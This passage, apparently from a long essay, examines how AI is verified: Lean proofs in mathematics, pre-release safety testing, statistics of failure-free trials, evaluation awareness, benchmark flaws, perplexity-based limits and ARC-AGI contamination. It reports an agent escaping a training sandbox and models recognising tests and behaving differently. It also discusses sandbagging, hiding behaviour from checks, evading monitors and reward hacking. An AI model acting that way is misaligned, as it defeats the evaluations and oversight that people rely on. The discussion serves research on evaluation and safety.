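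Lean can reliably check a proof of a formal statement, but that statement may differ from the problem people cared about. Suppose a conjecture concerns all positive whole numbers, but the person who translates it into Lean forgets to exclude zero. A counterexample at zero would then pass every check without disproving the conjecture. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of the October results came with complete Lean certificates, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

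Formal checking is still valuable, especially for proofs too long for one person to check. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, takes up about 15,000 pages. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) thank 18 people by name for finding errors in their multi-volume account of the proof. A proof checker wouldn't detect a wrong reference, but it would reject any step that didn't follow, even on a page few people had read.

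A checker confirms each step of a proof but doesn't show which steps matter, so it can't close the gap that worries the medallists. It also can't be used until somebody has chosen a statement to prove. Bessis says the hard part of another of his best results was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. The proof then took a few pages. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) asks whether AI can also create new problems, conjectures and fields, and mentions colleagues who think it never will. Passing a test made of problems already stated is weak evidence either way about whether AI can create new ones.

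### Three replies

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding is relative and has changed before, as mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols and then to computer-assisted proofs. No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. He regards theorems that a machine has proved and checked as additions to the toolkit.

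This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject such theorems. It answers the medallists less well, because using a theorem as a tool requires only that it be true, while inventing the next tool often requires knowing why it is true. Nguyen compares mathematicians with navigators, who once struggled to find their longitude and now read it from a satellite receiver. But most mathematicians, unlike navigators, want the reason as well as the answer. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that people who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's 372 papers would do all sorts of new things with them. He adds that people could also leave the understanding and applying to AI, an option the medallists hardly consider.

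M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, thinks mathematicians should examine their own institutions. Universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at it. Bessis similarly complains of a culture in which definitions earn "zero points" and expository work counts against its author. The criticism is fair to the declaration, which proposes no changes to academic rewards, but not to Tao, whose essay had already called for less emphasis on being first and more on exposition and refereeing.

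Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems yet stay weak at explaining them. Some evidence supports him. First Proof tests AI on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online, and in its second round experts graded the answers for exposition as well as correctness. According to Tao, at least one of four AI systems, using models publicly available in May, earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The Navier–Stokes paper may therefore reflect haste more than a lasting limit on what AI can explain. But better explanations would help people only if they had time to read them, and the number of proofs is growing much faster than the number of mathematicians.

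Gowers disputes the declaration's account of what mathematicians want. He places them along a spectrum, from those who seek understanding because it helps them solve problems to those who solve problems because it helps them understand. He doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. A machine that solves a problem first takes away what they wanted to do, rather than corrupting a proxy for it. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, and his reply makes it look worse for these mathematicians, since a good explanation of the machine's proof would not console them much.

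### Tao's proposals

In his essay, Tao tries to say what mathematicians should want from problem-solving if solutions become abundant. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds a requirement each time he sees how the goal could go wrong. The result has five stages:

1. Generate a proof.
2. Verify that it is correct.
3. Explain it clearly.
4. Have other mathematicians digest and accept it.
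5. Work it into the standard theory of the subject, often with a better proof.

AI speeds up the first two stages most, so Tao expects a backlog of proofs at the later stages. The last stage is the slowest and, in his view, the most valuable. It produced the textbooks and theories that today's AI systems trained on.

He warns that even clear writing can become a misleading target. In a human paper, readers can often tell from an apology or an unusually careful lemma that the author found that part difficult. An AI can edit out these signs, making hard and routine steps look equally easy. A developer who rewarded a model for readability could therefore get papers that are pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

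Tao's most definite proposal is that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. The rule tests the people who submit the proof and leaves open whether the AI understands it. Authors can rehearse a talk, but it is still harder to fake than a well-written paper because experts in the audience can ask unexpected questions.

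In a post on 5 September, Tao also suggested that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, would give academic credit for compelling "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have for new proofs. Both ideas would reward what the medallists value, but someone would have to judge what counts as an insight or a good explanation, and no program can check that the way Lean checks a proof.

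The publication rule would slow AI mathematics to the speed at which people can learn it, which is largely its purpose. But if a company held back a verified disproof because nobody could explain it, other mathematicians might spend years trying to prove a false statement. A public registry of checked proofs, which Tao lists among the projects he wants mathematicians to build on, would avoid this. A result could appear there as soon as a computer had verified it, while journals waited for someone who could explain it.

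## Verifying safety and competence before release

A company that releases a dangerous AI model may be unable to take it back, and no program can certify a model as safe the way Lean certifies a proof. Evaluators and regulators therefore rely on tests to decide whether a model may go on the market and with what precautions.

### The case for release testing

Supporters of fixed external tests argue that someone should test a model against a criterion set in advance, and that the result should decide whether the company releases it. They reason that some errors are severe and irreversible, and that the developer's confidence is weak evidence that such errors won't happen. The system's own account of itself is even weaker evidence. Fixing the criterion beforehand stops the developer from relaxing it as the launch approaches, and people outside the company need results they can compare.

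Some errors would be irreversible. Once a company has published a model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections), anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can make people forget instructions for producing a pathogen. Flaws also spread unusually widely because millions of people use the same model at once. But most faults can be corrected after release. If a chatbot gives bad cooking advice, the company can see the problem and fix it, as software companies have always done. The possibility of irreversible errors therefore supports strict tests for a few dangers much better than it supports testing for everything.

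There is a case for testing models well before release, because a test just before release comes too late for accidents that happen during training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

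Developers know their models better than anyone, so their judgment has some value. But they lose money by delaying release, and the staff who judge a model are often colleagues of the people who built it. Training also shapes what a model says about its own safety, so a model trained to sound trustworthy will sound that way even if it is unsafe.

It helps to fix the criterion first. Suppose a company decides in January to hold back any model that raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. In June, a week before launch, its new model raises success by 12 points. Staff would otherwise find reasons to accept that result, some of them possibly good, but the January decision means they have to argue for changing a rule they wrote when they had less to gain from changing it. The drawback is that a badly chosen criterion also stays in place, which was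 Deutsch's worry about holding every pathogen laboratory to one standard. A reasonable compromise is to let people revise the criterion in public before they know how the next model scores.

If each company gives a regulator results from a different private test, the regulator can't tell which model is more dangerous. A common test makes the results comparable, but it also gives every developer the same target, which invites the distortions that Goodhart's law describes. The argument for checks that have consequences is a good one, but it doesn't show that existing tests are good enough to serve as those checks.

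### Company frameworks and the EU's code

The largest developers have adopted safety frameworks that follow this reasoning. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the frameworks set out how and when a developer will test for dangerous capabilities and how the results will affect its decisions. Developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, evaluators can have novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

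The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

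Although such criteria are external to the model, the company that sets them can rewrite them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly. This exception is understandable, since one company's restraint might achieve little if the others carry on. But it lets the company change its requirements under commercial pressure, which setting fixed requirements was supposed to prevent.

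The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a framework with measurable tiers of risk and to deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable before putting it on the market. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must normally also bring in independent evaluators.

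The code therefore gives outsiders a larger role in the checking than in setting the criterion. Each company still proposes its own line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, though it has to show its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

Both the code and the company frameworks often require someone to show that a risk stays below a certain level. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, warns that this is becoming difficult. If a model can't do a necessary step of a biological attack, evaluators can infer that it won't be much help with the whole attack. Once it can do every step in the test, they can no longer infer this or tell how far its ability extends beyond the test. This was the position of the developers who added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. The post suggests measuring models on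 unsolved problems instead, which would be harder to exhaust. But AI solved many of them in 2026, and skill at mathematics is a poor guide to skill with pathogens.

### No failures in 1,000 trials

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 independent trials at random from the situations in which people will use a model, and the model fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. The highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

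(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

Under the statistical rule of three, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. For 1,000 clean trials, the limit is about 0.3 percent, which would mean 3 million failures over a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes 3 million clean trials, and lowering it to one in a billion takes 3 billion.

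NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made the classic version of this argument in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The most critical aircraft systems should fail no more than about once in a billion hours. A billion hours is 114,000 years, and showing that rate with 95 percent confidence would take three times as long. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

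Combining programs that separate teams have written could avoid this if the programs fail independently. If two such programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and testing each program for 300,000 hours is feasible. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so their programs' failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence to the required precision would take as much testing as before. The same problem affects a chatbot with a filter, since a disguised request may get past both.

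Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, an AI company can run millions of short trials in a day. For many harms, choosing the right trials is therefore harder than running enough of them. Nobody knows beforehand how a billion people will use a new model, and some of them will be looking for weaknesses. If an attack works in 0.3 percent of independent attempts, an attacker who tries about 230 times has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

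Failures that build up slowly are also easy to miss. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that a system can look safe in single exchanges and fail over longer use. For example, someone may spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages, or plant a false memory that affects later sessions. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, but its logic is sound, because even a thousand one-message trials cannot bound the rate of failures that need fifty messages to develop.

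Testing is much better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it is absent. A model that writes one working cyberattack has shown that it can, even if many earlier attempts didn't work. If it never writes one, it may be unable to, or the evaluators may have prompted it badly, given it too little time, or tested a model that was deliberately underperforming. The statistics are also more informative after a failure. One genuine failure in 1,000 trials implies, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate of at least 0.005 percent, or about 51,000 failures in a billion uses.

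This resembles Popper's point about the black swan, except that trials without a failure are useful evidence here, because they rule out high failure rates. About 300 such trials are enough for a manufacturer that only needs to know that its product fails less than once in a hundred uses.

### Detecting a test and behaving differently in it

The arithmetic assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make this assumption false. In a bad case, a model might recognise 90 percent of the 1,000 trials as tests and always behave well in those. Only about 100 trials would then be evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. If the model recognised every trial, the test would set no upper limit on that rate.

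For this to happen, a model has to detect the test and behave differently because of it. Researchers know much more about detection than about the change in behavior. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use. Each of 12 models read the transcripts and answered questions such as whether the purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure the model's performance. The researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, because a question that works well for one model may work badly for another.

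The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than its predecessors.

These scores depend a good deal on the materials. In a separate experiment on real-use transcripts, which model had written the replies explained 11.25 percent of the variation in the judgements, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's replies the most natural. The choice of question mattered too. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 usually judged that the task came from a test, but almost never that the purpose was to measure performance. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice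 unprompted, assuming that the models answer honestly, but did not measure whether a model acts on what it notices.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) studied detection and behaviour in 37 smaller models that anyone can download. Twenty-four did better than chance at telling tests from real use in a set of 500 conversations. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Making a model ten times larger raised its score by about 0.07, while training it to follow instructions raised it by between 0.05 and 0.17.

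Much of this skill came from recognizing a format. The researchers also used a set of prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well on the conversations fell to about chance. A model that relies on format may therefore mistake a real user's neatly written request for a test.

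Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, either plain or with a sentence of context, to see whether their behaviour changed. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, which fits the worry that models behave better when tested. But it fell further, to 12.2 percent, when the prompt described the situation as real. Models that behaved well only when tested should have complied more in that case. Instead, the models seem to comply less whenever the prompt stresses that the answer matters.

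Some effects on individual models were large. For example, calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. But only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and context had a statistically significant effect. In another experiment, on a single small DeepSeek model, outright refusals fell from 16.5 to 10.7 percent when a task was hypothetical instead of real. Compliance barely changed (11.2 against 11.4 percent), because the model mostly replaced refusals with ambiguous answers.

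The researchers then checked whether their measures of awareness were correlated. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant, a strong negative one (−0.79) between detecting tests and resisting the effects of context. They conclude that no single awareness score can show how safely a model will behave after release. This seems right for these models, but the largest had 32 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for the leading systems.

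A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked in six open models for a pattern of internal activity that distinguished prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" from prompts about an AI evaluator. In every model, the pattern also helped to distinguish benchmark questions from real chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, three times each, at least 93.9 percent of every model's answers gave no sign that it suspected a test. The strength of the pattern hardly predicted which answers did give a sign (the correlation was below 0.19). The pattern may partly reflect format, since benchmark questions don't look much like ordinary chats. But when the researchers strengthened the evaluation side of the pattern in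 some of the models, those models mentioned being tested more often.

Evaluation awareness has already stopped one outside assessment. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which a third-party evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Declining was the right decision, because a certificate based on those tests might have been worthless. But the evaluator could see the problem only because the model put its suspicions into words. An equally suspicious model that kept quiet might have received a clean assessment. This gives developers an incentive to train models to keep quiet, which they could do without making the models any less aware.

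### What safety benchmarks leave out

A model that behaves the same in tests and in use can still pass a benchmark that measures the wrong things. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent covered only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful prompts. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. This imbalance is partly unavoidable, since nobody can write an answer key for a danger nobody has thought of, but it limits what passing a benchmark can show about a model's safety.

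Seventy-nine percent of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which treat a rude joke and a bomb recipe as one failure each. Just 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues also object that benchmark designers ignore how often each kind of request occurs. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of such requests in real use:

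estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using a public collection of real chats to estimate prevalence. The paper's results for the last two categories don't follow from its formula, so the final column uses recalculated values.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate (%) | Share of real requests (%) | Requests not refused, per million of all requests |
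|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8 | 0.05 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1 | 0.14 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6 | 0.79 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8 | 5.93 | 9,010 |

The refusal rates differ by less than 20 points, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. For everyday harms, the estimated frequencies are more useful than a refusal rate alone. They are less useful for rare catastrophes, where one answer to one determined person may matter more than thousands of mildly offensive answers. A refusal rate also measures only what a model wrote and leaves out any effect on people.

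For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, most of whom worked in industry. The builders hoped that benchmarks would measure progress, allow comparisons and hold companies to account, but they were often unsure whether anyone used theirs. One recalled, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used." Another thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

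When the interviewees in industry made decisions about their own products, they used internal tests, user logs, feedback and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. They didn't use published benchmarks. It was also hard to agree on the right answers. A developer who worked on mental health said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm.

Five people are a tiny sample, and they worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and well-being, not biological weapons or cyberattacks. Still, their account undermines the claim that common tests give outsiders comparable results. If companies base their decisions on private tests, outsiders are comparing scores that the companies don't rely on.

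### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a much simpler common measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI owes most of its intelligence to training models to predict data, and that other methods mostly harness this intelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th correct token a probability of pᵢ,

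perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. In this debate the measure is also called pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI also published its own scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while the latest models score below 0.8. (These must be logarithms, since perplexity itself can't be less than 1.)

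On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure as the "closest approximation of model IQ". They proposed that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

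Perplexity has advantages over benchmarks. A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, whereas pretraining loss has kept falling. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete. Evaluation awareness is also probably less of a problem, because perplexity is computed from the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary text, without giving the model a task.

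Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal, shares Anthropic's loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. But *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes three drawbacks Kaplan sees in using loss as a limit.

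Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post from before Kaplan's reply, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining, so nearly all the progress between them must have come from elsewhere.

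The measure is also easy to game. Developers who cheat on a test usually want their model to look better, but under a limit they would want it to look worse. Kaplan thinks that changes such as adjusting the training method could worsen the loss without weakening the model, so developers could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. Even without cheating, comparisons are difficult because, as the blog post notes, companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which changes the scores. The post suggests starting with the trend within each company's own family of models.

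Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore shift effort to the stage where reward hacking occurs.

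These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to take, and a model that recognised a test of evading monitors could hide its ability. Neither proposal explains how developers would show that they understood a model well enough, compared with before, to justify crossing the next limit.

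## Keeping tests apart from training and renewing them

When a model fails a test, its developer will try to fix the model, and the fix tends to be tailored to that test. Evaluators have therefore looked for ways to keep external tests while limiting how far the results shape the system. They can reserve some tests for verification, keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, or let the criterion change as the system learns.

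### Tests that nobody trains on

The developer can freely use one set of tests to steer development, while the examiner holds back another to verify the finished system. They have to agree beforehand which set is which, because a developer who sees both results could otherwise claim that the better one came from the real test.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) developed an extra instruction for AI agents by experimenting with a set of puzzle games, then found that it also helped on AGI Maze, a collection of labyrinths that had played no part in choosing the instruction. This is better evidence of a general improvement than another gain on the original games would have been. But if the researchers revise the instruction to do better in the labyrinths, they will need a third set of tasks to test it.

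Information can leak even when the examiner never shows anyone the questions. Suppose there are 100 ways to disguise a harmful request, and half of them get past a model's safeguards. The examiner secretly picks ten at random and finds that five work. The developer learns which five and trains the model until it resists them. The model then resists all ten disguises on the retest, but its failure rate across all 100 has fallen only from 50 percent to 45 percent, because 45 of the 90 untested disguises still work. The retest is misleading even though everyone acted honestly and the fixes were real. Retesting with ten new disguises would have revealed the problem, since about five would have worked.

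The examiner could report only whether the model passed. This slows the leak of information about the test, much as the Ladder does on a public leaderboard, but the developer doesn't learn what to fix. That is a serious drawback when the point of the test is to get a safer model.

Even with new questions each time, a developer who keeps trying will eventually pass by luck. Suppose a model mishandles 5 percent of all requests, and passes if it mishandles no more than two out of 100 on the test. Its chance of passing is 12 percent. If the developer makes useless changes and tries again with 100 new requests each time, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 47 percent. An examiner who expects five attempts could demand a perfect score, which would cut the chance of passing at least once to about 3 percent. But a much better model, which mishandles only 1 percent of requests,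 would then have a 37 percent chance of passing on its first attempt instead of 92 percent. A longer test would distinguish the two models better, at greater expense. At the least, examiners should publish the number of attempts along with the result.

Training a model directly against a safety check can teach it to hide unwanted behaviour instead of stopping it, because the training rewards either one as long as the check detects nothing. To find out which has happened, the developer needs another check that was not used in training.

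### Humanity's Last Exam and newly written questions

A public test becomes less useful over time even if nobody deliberately trains on it. Quanta Magazine writes that new benchmarks for language models appear and are beaten with "clockwork regularity". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI tried to make one that would last longer. They asked experts in many subjects for very hard questions with short, checkable answers, and rejected questions that leading models could already answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), the paper presenting the test, reported a best score of 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools.

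Models clearly improved a great deal, but the two scores probably exaggerate the improvement. The makers rejected questions that models could answer, which lowered the early scores. The later model also had tools. Most of the questions are public, so if the tools included web search, the model could have found the questions discussed online. The makers kept some questions private to check whether models did suspiciously better on the public ones.

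Publishing the questions did let outsiders check the answers. In 2025, the research nonprofit FutureHouse estimated that about 29 percent of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research. The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on it. This score can't be compared with Fable 5.2's score on the original, because both the model and the questions differ.

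Examination boards face the same problem and often deal with it by repeating a few questions from one year to the next. If this year's candidates do better on the repeated questions, the examiners have some evidence that the candidates improved, not just that the exam got easier. AI evaluators could do this too, but the repeated questions are the oldest and so the most likely to have leaked. Running old and new models on both versions of the test works better, if the old models are still available.

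Evaluators can also test a model on questions written after it finished training. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects programming-contest problems and their dates, so evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems that the website LeetCode published from September 2023 on than on older ones, which suggests that it had seen many of the older problems. The method needs a steady supply of new problems, and a new problem may still closely resemble an old one.

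### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. In each task, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Every task follows a different rule, and official scores come from tasks that the public can't see. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder version in March 2025.

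These precautions prevented developers from training on the answers, but secrecy was not enough. When Chollet, Knoop and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's own numbers for the colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). They infer that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how training on such material could raise scores without any leak of the private tasks. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning. The private tasks are then so similar to the training material that keeping them secret makes little difference. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether any company had done this on purpose or how much it had helped.

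Tests are also hard to keep secret when a company runs its model on its own servers, because the examiner has to send the questions there. The foundation therefore tests commercial models on "semi-private" tasks and keeps a fully private set for its competition. The best score on that set in the 2025 competition was 24 percent. By December 2026 it was 91.25 percent, and four teams had passed 85, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winning programs can run offline, so memorized answers probably don't explain the rise, though training on similar tasks may have contributed.

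The third version, from March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a handful of actions but no instructions. It has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned on harder levels. The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100 percent means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

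An in-house studio made these games. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, and had ordinary people try each game. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. A program pressing buttons at random had to fail even after a million moves, except on the easy opening levels.

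At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100 percent for people and 0.26 percent for frontier AI. The table shows some of the scores ARC Prize has listed since then, in percent.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
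| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 score about the same on the older versions but far apart on the new one. This is a good argument for renewing tests, but part of the difference comes from the software around the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Even tripled, GPT-5.6's score of 7.78 percent would be far below GPT-6's, so the software doesn't explain the whole difference between the models.

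But it can change the order at the top. GPT-6.2's perfect score came with preserved reasoning. Faisal reports that under the standard set-up, which is the same for every company, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent. The higher scores are probably more useful to a buyer who wants to know what a product can do, since customers can use the same software. The standard set-up is better for comparing the models themselves. The foundation now publishes both results.

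Scores on the 25 public games are less informative. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported almost perfect results on them in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, when the best verified score on the semi-private games was 7.78 percent. Their software had the model write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happened in the game, which is a sensible way to learn a game. But when one model scored below 80 on a game, they also reran it with a second model and kept the higher score. Users outside a benchmark have no official score to help them decide when to try again. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reported near-perfect scores on the public games. Its researchers warned that some of the models might have been trained on the games and could recognise them by sight,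 even though the prompts left out their names.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize considers this a major milestone but not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Each game already has a winning condition that the player only has to discover, so the designers are generous in counting goal-setting among the abilities their games test. Deutsch has in mind a thinker who might also decide that winning is not worth pursuing.

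Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas. Its designers will have to find a way to score ideas they haven't had themselves. Chollet has also suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't depend on any one version of the test, and it is hard to game because a developer can't train on tasks that nobody has invented yet. It would make a poor pass mark for a regulator, though, because a failure to find such a task may only mean that people haven't looked hard enough.

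Private tests also require outsiders to trust the examiner. The experts who found wrong answers in six physics benchmarks needed to see the questions and solutions. An examiner can allow some of this checking by publishing each set of questions after replacing it, and by letting independent auditors read the current set in confidence. Publication would help developers train for the next version, so the examiner would have to change the kind of question as well as the specific questions. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends this because a model trained on millions of tasks of one kind may not need to learn anything new to solve another of that kind.

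### Tasks that develop with the learner

A private, frequently replaced test still measures a system against a goal that somebody else chose. Lehman and Stanley's work on novelty search had questioned whether ambitious searches should have such goals at all. In 2019 they joined Rui Wang and Jeff Clune in building POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which invents tasks while it trains agents to do them. It begins with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and repeats these steps:

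1. Train each walker on its own obstacle course.
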